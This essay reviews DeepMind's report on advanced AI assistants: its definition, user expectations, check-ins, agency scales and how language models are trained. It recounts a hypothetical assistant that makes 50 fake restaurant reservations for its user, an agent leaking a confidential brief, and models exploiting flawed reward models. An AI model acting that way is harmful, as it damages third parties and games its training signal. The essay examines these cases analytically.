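# How Google DeepMind's 2024 report defines advanced AI assistants, their technology and their roles

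## The report and the choices behind its definition

In everyday speech, an AI assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them, for example by setting a timer, drafting a letter or booking a table. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is a book-length report on the moral and social questions that more capable assistants raise. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it in April 2024. It has 57 authors, all but five of whom list an affiliation with Google or its unit Jigsaw, and its twenty chapters fill more than 200 pages before the bibliography. The report is intended as the first systematic treatment of the subject, for developers, policymakers, academics and the public. Most chapters cover a single ethical topic, such as manipulation, privacy or the effect on jobs. Chapters 2 to 4 lay the groundwork by explaining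 what an AI assistant is, what technology it runs on, and what roles it could fill.

### Ethics ahead of the technology

The authors were writing only months after the first advanced assistants appeared. They date the earliest, including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini models, to the second half of 2023, and they found few studies of the part such systems play in people's lives. They justify writing at this stage by citing David Collingridge's work of 1980, arguing that if society waits until it is certain of a technology's effects, it will probably be too late to intervene, and even more so to ask whether anyone should have built the technology at all.

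Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it deals with technology that often does not exist yet, though they want the speculation to rest on the best evidence about the present. It is sociotechnical because they study the software together with its users and the social system around both. They think a technology's moral character shows most fully at the level of that whole system. Groups of specialists, ethicists, engineers and designers each investigated a topic, and outside experts commented on the results.

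The report acknowledges that this method probably left its list of issues incomplete, and that a forecast made at one moment will overlook risks that appear only once people use the technology. It also warns of blind spots, because subject experts did most of the writing. It recommends that later researchers run participatory studies to include the views of the people affected, and experiments to check the report's empirical guesses. The section on limitations does not mention that nearly all the authors work for a company that builds assistants. This matters a little because the definition depends on what developers intend.

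### The definition, and the word "advanced"

Chapter 2 defines an AI assistant as an "artificial agent with a natural language interface". Its function is to plan a series of steps and carry them out "on the user's behalf", in at least one domain and in the way the user expects. An artificial agent here is a goal-directed, autonomous system that perceives and acts on an environment. The chapter does not claim that such a system has beliefs or desires.

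The word "advanced" in the report's title adds no condition to the definition. The abstract defines "advanced AI assistants" in almost the same terms that Chapter 2 uses for assistants in general, and the report counts Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa as AI assistants that have existed for over a decade. Those products used narrow AI for jobs such as turning text into speech or classifying what a speaker wanted. Newer assistants run on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many uses. According to the report, these assistants are likely to be more general and more autonomous, with a wider scope of action. "Advanced" is therefore a matter of degree, and the report sets no threshold for it.

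### An engineered concept

Conceptual analysis and conceptual engineering are two ways to define a term. In conceptual analysis, a philosopher studies how people already use a word and tries to state the conditions, ideally necessary and sufficient ones, under which it applies. In conceptual engineering, the philosopher starts from a purpose and works out what the word should mean to serve it. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate the difference with chance. People use the word loosely in everyday life, but that is no objection to the more precise definition statisticians use. Statisticians work with a probability measure, a function P that gives every event a number from 0 to 1. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + ….

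*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* designs a definition of "AI assistant" rather than analysing an existing concept, for two reasons. The term is new and people apply it loosely to many products, so there may be no single concept to analyse. A definition made for ethical and political discussion also limits that discussion to a clear class of systems and avoids side arguments about whether each example is "really" an assistant.

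Later evidence on whether the first reason holds up is indirect, because writers have mostly argued about the related word "agent". It is still relevant, since the report makes every assistant an agent. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed products and research and found the word applied to everything from systems that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Definitions also differed on whether they centred on the person, the computer system or the workflow. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, then proposed their own definition for the paper, as the DeepMind group had done for its report.

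The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed the field in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, all 18 of the sources compared mention objectives and outputs, most mention autonomy, and only four mention data or input. The definitions therefore share a core but differ beyond it, for example on how to distinguish an "AI agent" from "agentic AI". The OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, generally keeps the second term for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject this distinction as drawn by the European Data Protection Supervisor, because they consider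 a single system that has tools and pursues goals autonomously to be agentic AI already.

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the omission as deliberate. Lawmakers wrote a technology-neutral definition of an "AI system" so that they would not have to revise it with every new design, so the omission is not evidence that "agent" lacks a meaning. It did leave people unsure how the Act applied to agents. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition might not capture what agents do autonomously. By May 2026 the Commission had updated its official answers to confirm that the Act covers agents, according to *European Commission confirms that AI brokers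 are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA. According to those answers, published as *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, people use the term inconsistently and its boundary is blurry, but they broadly agree that an agent must take in input from its environment and act on it.

The premise that the term is unsettled therefore looks right about borderline cases but too pessimistic about the core meaning. The DeepMind definition includes most of that core, namely goals, actions and autonomy. The report deliberately adds the parts that separate an assistant from other agents: a user, a conversation with that user, and the user's expectations.

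An engineered definition can still fail if it serves its purpose badly. Gabriel and colleagues want to define a class of systems that raise a "homogenous set" of ethical considerations. Their class is clear enough, but the considerations are not very homogeneous, because the class includes both a program that only arranges meetings and one that tutors, coaches and gives financial advice. The meeting program raises few of the worries about emotional dependence discussed at length in later chapters.

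### Function over capability

The second choice is whether to define a system by what it can do or by what it is for. "A system that can perform administrative tasks for its user" is a capability definition. Replacing "can" with "ought to" makes it a functional definition. The report defines a system's function as roughly "what its designers intend it to do".

One of the report's reasons for defining AI assistants by function is that people already define human social roles that way. A sales assistant, for example, is someone whose job requires her to recommend products to shoppers, not just anyone who could. Defining AI assistants in the same way lets ethicists draw on what everyone already understands about assisting.

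The other reason for defining AI assistants by a stated function is that one can then say when a system malfunctions, and when it does the right thing by an unintended mechanism. The report's example, in a footnote, is a system that sends an email for its user in a way the user did not expect. If an AI assistant were by definition a system that performs tasks in line with its user's expectations, this system would not be an AI assistant, and the study of AI assistants would exclude its failure. That would be absurd for anyone who works on safety. Under the functional definition, the system is an assistant that has malfunctioned.

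The conclusion is sound, but the example rules out only a definition based on what a system *does*. The capability definition in the main text is based on what a system *can do*. A program that botches one email may still be able to send emails properly, just as a pianist who hits a wrong note can still play the piano. A better example is a product that companies sell as an assistant but that gets most of its tasks wrong. A capability definition would exclude this product because it lacks the capability, yet an ethicist should want to examine it.

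Functional definitions have the opposite weakness of missing capabilities that nobody planned. Mitchell and colleagues instead define AI agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". They rank systems on a five-level scale, from models whose output has no effect on how the program runs to models that write and execute new code, and argue that risk to people grows with the control users hand over. Their definition suits this argument better than a functional one would, because a system at the top of the scale can harm people whatever its makers intended.

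### Whose intention?

Gabriel and colleagues take an assistant's function to depend on what its developers intend. General-purpose products are less of a problem for this choice than they may seem, even though people constantly use them for things their makers never thought of. The makers of a general assistant intend it to do what its user asks, within limits, so a user who has it plan a funeral is using it as intended. The user's wishes also enter through the last part of the definition, because developers intend the system to meet its user's expectations, and those expectations determine what it has to do.

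The same reply applies to part of a legal criticism by Osmond and Jego. They object to the AI Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" because an agent finds its own path to a goal and its developer cannot foresee the steps. But unforeseen steps do not change what a system is for, just as an unexpected route does not change what a taxi is for.

In their other, harder example, a company takes a language model that someone else has released, wraps it in software that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal, and connects it to a live database. The model's developer may have intended none of this. Chapter 2 ties function to the intentions of "the developers" as though they were one group, and gives no rule for cases where one developer builds on another's work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain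 a rule that would work here. A company that modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the first provider remains responsible for the original. Using the system unmodified does not make a company the provider of a new one. Applied to functions, the rule would be that a company gives a system a new function by remaking it, but not by merely using it. The company with the database would then have built an assistant, whatever the model's developer wanted, provided that the result meets the other conditions.

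The same guidelines also show the limits of relying on intention. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies to systems "intended to interact" directly with them. For agents, however, the European Commission asks whether they are "capable of interacting" with people while doing tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. A provider often cannot know in advance whether its agent will write to a person, so the Commission wants the agent designed to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A system's capabilities matter more than its intended use when the duty is owed to strangers, so a purely functional definition would be a poor basis for such a rule.

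### No moral test

The third choice is to keep moral conditions out of the definition. Gabriel and colleagues don't require an assistant to promote its user's well-being, or to strengthen the user's autonomy by helping them choose better, as a moralised definition might. They argue that the ethical study of assistants is young and that a moralised definition would need a worked-out view of how people should design and deploy assistants. Reasonable people also disagree about which goals an assistant may pursue, and a neutral definition lets them debate the same thing. One could add that a moralised definition would exclude the worst cases, because an assistant that made its user miserable would not count as an assistant, just as the failed email program did not.

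A functional definition still contains an "ought", but on the whole it is not a moral one. Someone can say that a thumbscrew ought to hurt, meaning that one that doesn't is a bad thumbscrew, without approving of torture. Similarly, a program built to help its owner write fraudulent letters to pensioners is, by this definition, an AI assistant that works well if it writes them as the owner expects.

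The wording of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* sometimes makes it unclear whether its definition is morally neutral. The report's sales assistant has "contractual duties", but a contract binds a person in a way that a design does not bind a machine. The report also says that AI assistants are not the kind of thing that "should" set and pursue goals of their own, which sounds more like advice to the industry than a description of a product. It holds that assistants "ought largely to act in line with user expectations", and a footnote adds that the interests of society and of developers are "ethically relevant" too. That footnote seems out of place if "ought" refers only to design. Still, the sentence can be read in a way that keeps the definition neutral. Developers who train an assistant to refuse the fraudulent letters have deliberately built it to disappoint some of its users, and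 "largely" allows for that. The sentence would then describe a design decision, though one made for moral reasons.

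## The five conditions an AI assistant must meet

Chapter 2 of the DeepMind report sets five conditions. An AI assistant must be an agent, have a natural-language interface, act on a user's behalf, work in one or more domains, and act in line with the user's expectations. Only the last three describe a function. The first two require capabilities, so a product too broken to act towards any goal would not meet the definition, whatever its makers intended.

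Gabriel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a restaurant booking. A user asks the assistant to book a table for that evening. The assistant asks what cuisine, location and time the user wants, and checks the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web, shows the user some options, and fills in and submits the form on the chosen restaurant's website.

### Agency

The booking assistant qualifies as a goal-directed, autonomous agent because it works out what information is missing and gets it without anyone dictating its steps. According to Chapter 2, calculators, translators and compilers don't qualify because they perform tasks "in a predetermined way". That description fits a calculator better than a modern translation program, which may run on the same kind of language model as an assistant. The translation program still differs from the booking assistant because it stops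 after returning its text, whereas the assistant finds a meeting in the calendar and then looks for a later table.

Philosophers usually call a person an agent when beliefs and desires cause the person's actions in the right way. The report does not require this of AI assistants. It leaves open the possibility that talking as if an assistant had beliefs may help people predict its behaviour, and even that human agency may be nothing more than being predictable in this way.

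Gabriel and colleagues also deny that an assistant is merely part of its user's mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described an Alzheimer's patient who relies on a notebook in place of memory. They counted the notebook as part of the patient's mind because its entries guide the patient's conduct much as beliefs guide other people's. An assistant that stores its user's plans and preferences could play a similar role. Gabriel and colleagues accept this, but they insist that the assistant is also a single agent that carries out tasks.

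The distinction matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people concerned want. Unlike a notebook, which may contain a wrong address but can't act on it, an assistant has enough autonomy to act against the expectations of its user, its developer or society, for example by booking the wrong restaurant. If the assistant were part of the user's mind, its actions would be the user's own, and it would be hard to say what the developer was responsible for.

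Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh who co-wrote the report, worries that people will read too much into this agency. In an interview published as *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (Hendrix, 2024), she warned that the systems' command of language gives them an "often seamless appearance of human-like agency". They can say they want to help so convincingly that treating them as tools will feel unnatural, though in her view they no more have feelings than a calculator does. She added that this appearance is commercially very attractive. Chapter 2 distinguishes assistants from calculators by what they do and makes no claim about experience, so her comparison doesn't contradict it. The comparison does show how easily a reader could take "agent" to mean more than the chapter intends.

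Official definitions invite the same mistake. Osmond and Jego found guidance from the European Commission, New Zealand and New South Wales that credits agents with reasoning, judgement or decisions. They object that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one). They argue that regulators who believe in machine judgement will try to govern it instead of checking which databases and services the developer let the system reach. The practical advice is good, because the booking assistant can spend its user's money only if it has access to a payment service, whether or not it has judgement. The objection to the words is weaker, because predicting tokens could be how a model reasons, just as switching transistors is how a calculator adds. Their own definition also has agents "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", which is close to Chapter 2's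 wording.

### Conversation in both directions

An assistant takes instructions in ordinary language, replies, and asks for clarification. The medium can be text, speech or Braille. This condition excludes a self-driving car's motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path, because it accepts only a restricted set of inputs. A car would meet this condition if a passenger could ask it for "somewhere quiet to eat" and it asked what sort of food they wanted.

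Chapter 2 gives moral reasons for including the interface. Conversation makes assistants a social technology, lets users make far more varied requests than a control panel would, and opens advanced AI to people without technical training, if the assistant handles their language. The fifth condition adds another reason, because an assistant that cannot ask questions cannot find out whether its user would object to a plan.

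### On the user's behalf, in one or more domains

Acting on a user's behalf involves what the report calls bounded autonomy, meaning that the assistant chooses and carries out steps within the user's goals and does not pursue goals of its own. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM (2025) describe this as autonomy over means rather than ends. They require an agent to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. None of this requires it to choose the objective. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people still set most AI agents' goals. They explain the appeal of leaving the means to the machine with the example of a driverless taxi, where a passenger wants to name a destination without specifying every turn.

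An assistant that is free to choose its means can still choose harmful ones. Vallor imagines a user who asks for a quiet, uncrowded restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table at a place the user likes, then makes 50 fake reservations under invented names to keep the other tables empty. The restaurant loses business, and other people lose their chance of a table. The assistant has not set a goal of its own, because the fake reservations serve the user's request for a quiet dinner. The plan therefore meets the condition of bounded autonomy. If it counts as a malfunction under the definition, that must be because it goes against the user's expectations.

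The "user" need not be one person. A personal assistant serves one individual, a semi-personal one serves a small group such as a family or the staff of a small business, and an impersonal one serves anybody who meets some condition, such as any customer who needs help. The report is mainly about personal assistants. The phrase "on the user's behalf" fits impersonal ones less well. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans, 2025), an article in *Nature*, describes how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. A tribunal held the airline to the offer. The chatbot was assisting the customer, but its offer committed the airline.

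The fourth condition excludes almost nothing, since any useful agent works in at least one domain. It is there to make clear that an assistant need not be a generalist. Human assistants range from a physician assistant who specialises in surgery to a chief executive's personal assistant, and AI assistants can vary as widely. The restaurant booking belongs to one domain, secretarial work, but it still requires general abilities such as understanding language and drawing inferences.

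### The user's expectations

The fifth condition is that an assistant should carry out instructions without surprising its user. Chapter 2 explains this in terms of credences, or degrees of belief. A user who gives an instruction considers some ways of carrying it out more likely than others, and the assistant should avoid the ones the user considers unlikely.

The chapter gives no formula for surprise, but information theory has a natural one. If *c* is the user's credence that the assistant will adopt a strategy, the surprise of that strategy is −log₂ *c* bits. A strategy the user is certain of has 0 bits of surprise, and each halving of the credence adds 1 bit. The credences below are invented for illustration.

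| Strategy for the quiet dinner | User's credence | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Book one table in the ordinary way | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| Ask for a private room the user did not know about | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| Add 50 fake reservations | 0.000001 | 19.9 bits |
| Add 50 fake reservations, for a user who is used to this | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |

Suppose the assistant may act freely up to 5 bits of surprise, which corresponds to the user thinking an action has about a 3 per cent chance of happening. It makes the ordinary booking and, for a normal user, avoids the fake ones. The rule has to use what the user expects beforehand, because an assistant that only tried to prevent the feeling of surprise could do so by hiding the fake reservations.

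The calculation also depends on how finely the strategy is described. Suppose the user would be equally happy with any of 20 restaurants at any of six times, and thinks all 120 combinations are equally likely. Each exact booking then has a credence of 0.9/120, or a surprise of about 7 bits, and the rule would forbid every one of them. To avoid this, the assistant must group bookings whose differences don't matter to the user, so it needs to know what the user cares about as well as what the user expects.

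Even then, surprise is a poor guide to whether a plan is good. The rule forbids booking the private room, even though it is better than anything the user had in mind. The report's solution is for the assistant to check in with the user before doing something they may not expect. Once the assistant has asked about the private room, the user is no longer surprised by the booking, and it can go ahead. Check-ins also let the user redirect the assistant during a long task.

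A check-in does not prevent the harm in the last row of the table, because an assistant has no reason to ask about a harmful act that its user fully expects. Chapter 2 says that expectations will change as people learn what their assistants do, so a user could come to expect fake restaurant reservations after a few quiet dinners. The report addresses this outside the rule, in a footnote saying that the interests of society and developers also count. Gabriel made the same point in the interview with Hendrix, calling alignment "a multi-party question" because an instruction may affect somebody else. The *Nature* article suggests, as a starting point, that agents should do nothing that would be illegal for their users to do. It concedes that the law sometimes doesn't cover an act or is ambiguous, and fake restaurant reservations may be such a case in many places. The fifth condition therefore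 doesn't remove the need for separate rules to protect people other than the user.

### How often to ask

An assistant that checks in about everything saves its user little work, but checking in can prevent mistakes. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* gives the example of a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant sends it beyond the in-house team, exposing confidential material. Asking the lawyer first would have prevented this. The authors propose check-ins for high-stakes decisions, along with logs of what agents do and ways to correct mistakes.

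The rule about surprise should also account for the stakes. An assistant should ask the user when the probability of a mistake times the harm it would cause exceeds the burden of answering the question. Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer and the chance of a mistake is 2 per cent. If a wrong booking takes ten minutes to fix, the expected loss is 12 seconds and the assistant should go ahead. If a leaked brief causes 100 hours of work, the expected loss is two hours and it should ask. But whether an assistant asks depends on its own estimate of the risk. The lawyer's assistant might still have failed under this rule, because it did not register that the brief was for colleagues only and so misjudged the risk.

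Measurements from 2026 suggest that agents ask less than this reasoning would recommend, though most of the data on real use come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the company's coding agent, Claude Code, including a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

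Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. They found the opposite order in the Claude Code sessions, where the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Users also pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Not all of this pushback reflects a violated expectation, since a failed test may surprise nobody. The two studies cover different groups of users, which may explain some of the difference in how often the agent asks. Either way, users do a great deal of correcting after the agent has acted.

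Users seem to find approval requests burdensome. Claude Code by default requires approval for each action. Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently replaced approval in advance with supervision during the work. This works better for code that can be undone than for a legal brief that has already been sent.

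How often an agent asks questions also depends heavily on its model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on the same workplace tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. More questions are not always better, even if the user is patient. On simulated airline and retail tasks, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that some clarification raised success rates, but too much distracted the agent with redundant material.

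*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the fifth condition for everyday tasks. It gave nine models 74 tasks on websites, such as sending an email or booking a stay. Each model received each task once in its original wording and four times in the words of simulated users with different backgrounds, played by another model. The average share of requirements met fell from 69 per cent with the original wording to 44 per cent with the simulated users. Even when a task was fully completed, those users gave the top satisfaction rating only 63 per cent of the time. In one case, a retired user wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the automatic checker marked the task as failed, but the user rated it five out of five.

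Li and colleagues required one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a clarifying question, but this was not enough to recover the lost performance. Across the experiment, only 24 per cent of the agents' questions were about something the user had left out. Agents can also reach the right result without asking a question they should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) found that the model Terra reached the right final result in 23 of 28 web shopping and browsing tasks that called for clarification. In 20 of those 23 runs, it guessed correctly, picking an item while at least two readings of the request were still open.

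### Agency by degrees

The definition treats agency as something a system either has or lacks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces that test with four scales, each from 0 to 5. Gabriel is also first author on the DeepMind report, so the paper partly revises his own work.

*Autonomy* (A) is the capacity to act without outside direction. *Efficacy* (E) combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, which depends on whether it is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. *Goal complexity* (GC) rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. *Generality* (G) is the range of tasks a system can handle. The paper scores four systems on these properties.

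| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The DeepMind report counts ChatGPT as an assistant, and Claude with tools clearly meets its definition too, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades distinguish the two. ChatGPT-3.5 could recommend a quiet restaurant, but the user had to make the booking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with control of a browser, could submit the booking form, and in principle 50 more. Both systems score G.3, so the added danger comes from the other three scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes with its tools and deployment, and they want oversight to change with it, from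 periodic review at A.1 to possible continuous monitoring at A.4. A definition based on what developers intend can stay the same while a system's profile and the oversight it needs change.

Osmond and Jego reject the idea of "levels of autonomy". They argue that a language model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop that runs its outputs as commands and feeds back the results, and that a system either has such a loop or does not. They are right that adding the loop changes the system's structure, and the one-grade difference between A.2 and A.3 may understate that change. But systems with the same loop can still differ in autonomy. Claude Code has the loop whether its user approves each command or lets it run them all without approval, but it has much more autonomy in the second case. Chai and Railton also prefer profiles to a single ranking, and describe agents by seven capacities,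 including planning, learning and autonomy.

The four scales cannot replace the whole definition, because none of them measures conversation, service to a user or respect for expectations. Waymo's car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but is not an assistant. The top grade for goal complexity, GC.5, fits assistants only in part, because it covers systems that both interpret underspecified objectives and generate their own goals without limit. An assistant must interpret vague requests, such as to book "somewhere nice", but bounded autonomy rules out generating goals without limit.

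## How a language model is turned into an assistant

Chapter 3 of the DeepMind report, by Lisa Anne Hendricks and Verena Rieser, begins with "spoken dialogue systems", programs that could book restaurant tables by conversation long before large language models existed. Most handled a single task. Some had a separate planning module, and some entrants in a contest for Amazon's Alexa combined several specialised models to cover more subjects. But the systems mostly relied on templates and hand-written rules. A template such as "I found [number] restaurants in [area]" can't answer a user who asks which of them would suit a first date.

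Developers now start by training a general language model to predict text. They then adapt it to behave like a helper and connect it to outside software.

### Pre-training

Pre-training turns a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet, into a model that predicts the next token. In the chapter's example, the text so far is "Someone opened the...", and the model should find "door" more likely than "chair". Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer. For a text of T tokens w₁, w₂, …, training lowers the average loss

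L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "door" a probability of 0.6 and the text says "door", that token adds 0.51 to the sum. If the text says "chair" and the model gave it only 0.01, the token adds 4.6.

The trained model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the model runs again. Always picking the most likely token produces repetitive prose. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities gives more variety and the occasional odd choice.

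A model trained this way reproduces the faults of its data. Filters can remove offensive text, but according to the chapter, crude ones also remove dialects and words that matter to marginalised groups. The training loss also doesn't measure helpfulness. Given "Can you book me a table for tonight?", a pre-trained model may continue the text with another customer's question, because web pages often list questions one after another.

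Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced it. The chapter mistakenly gives the figure as 500 billion data points. Five hundred billion tokens was the most used for any of the 400 or so smaller models that the team trained first. The mistake is probably a slip, since Hendricks is an author of both works, but it obscures what was unusual about Chinchilla, which was trained on almost five times as much data as GPT-3.

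Hoffmann and colleagues used the smaller models to fit a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D tokens of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget who makes the model larger must train it on less data. The best approach was to increase both at the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same computing budget.

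Chapter 3 cites this result as showing that each model size has an optimal amount of training data, which is true only if the developer wants the best model for a given training budget. A company also pays for computing each time someone uses its assistant, so it may prefer to train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on much more data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, whereas the Chinchilla rule would give about 200 billion, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025).

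### Adaptation

The simplest way to adapt a language model is prompting. The developer puts a description of a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so even a company that only rents access to someone else's model can do it. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, by training the model on examples of good conversations, usually with the same loss as before. It requires many such examples, and it doesn't directly teach the model which of two passable replies is better.

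A reward model can teach this. People compare two replies to the same request x, and developers train a second model, r, to give the preferred reply y₊ a higher score than the rejected one, y₋. The usual loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers the first reply. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

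Developers can use the scores without changing the language model, by having it write several replies and discarding the bad ones. This is rejection sampling. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they update the language model itself to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL measures how much their probabilities differ. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. In theory, the best π multiplies each reply's probability under π₀ by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small β therefore lets the scores outweigh almost everything the model learned earlier. According to Chapter 3, RLHF often makes a model less harmful than fine-tuning or rejection sampling alone does.

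Because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, one variant of RLHF uses another AI model to judge the replies against a written list of principles, or "constitution". This saves labour, but the assistant is also trained on any systematic mistakes the judging model makes.

### What goes wrong with rewards

Hendricks and Rieser worry mainly that a language model will learn to exploit flaws in its reward model. A reward model meant to detect hate speech may learn that words for religious or ethnic groups usually signal hatred, and then penalise harmless sentences that contain them. Worse, the language model can get a good score by producing hateful text that avoids those words.

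The chapter also says that annotators disagree, and that developers often reduce their answers to a single verdict. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer a blunt reply and 40 per cent a gentle one. Under the formulas above, the reward model fits these judgements best when the blunt reply scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. If the two replies were equally likely before RLHF and β is 0.1, the odds afterwards are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the blunt reply, so the model will almost never give the reply that 40 per cent of annotators preferred.

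This is also one way training can make a model's output less varied, which the chapter names as another weakness. The chapter cites experiments in which making models less toxic also made them worse at modelling the language of different demographic groups. Developers had also tested adaptation mostly in English, so its benefits may not carry over to speakers of other languages. The chapter suggests letting annotators discuss their disagreements, or keeping them in the data.

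### Training on answers that can be checked

The biggest change since the chapter came out is a kind of training that needs no human preferences. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering, but the company published little about its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a method in detail. The Chinese company gave a pre-trained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers software could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the required format.

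For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training compared them with one another. An answer with reward rᵢ received the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If four answers are correct and earn 1 while twelve earn 0, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek kept a small penalty for drift, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version, so over the whole run the model could move a long way from where it started.

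The average score of this first model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it worked examples of reasoning. Chapter 3 describes step-by-step reasoning as something people prompt a model to do, but R1-Zero learned to do it because it led to more correct answers. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in the next model, R1, performance fell slightly.

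The older methods are still necessary where no program can check the answer, for example when judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful. To improve R1's general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies. Another of the company's models judged each pair four times. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them. It avoided reward models for the reasoning problems for the same reason. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports Hendricks and Rieser's warning. The same concern helped to shape the newer training method, which their account does not cover.

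### Tool use

R1 could reason about a restaurant booking but could not make one, because it had no tools. A model with tools works in a loop. Suppose a user asks for "a table for two near the office tonight, after my last meeting". The developer's software gives the model this request and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it writes a short piece of structured text that names the calendar tool and today's date. The software recognises this text as a tool call, looks up the calendar and adds to the model's input that the last meeting ends at 6.30.

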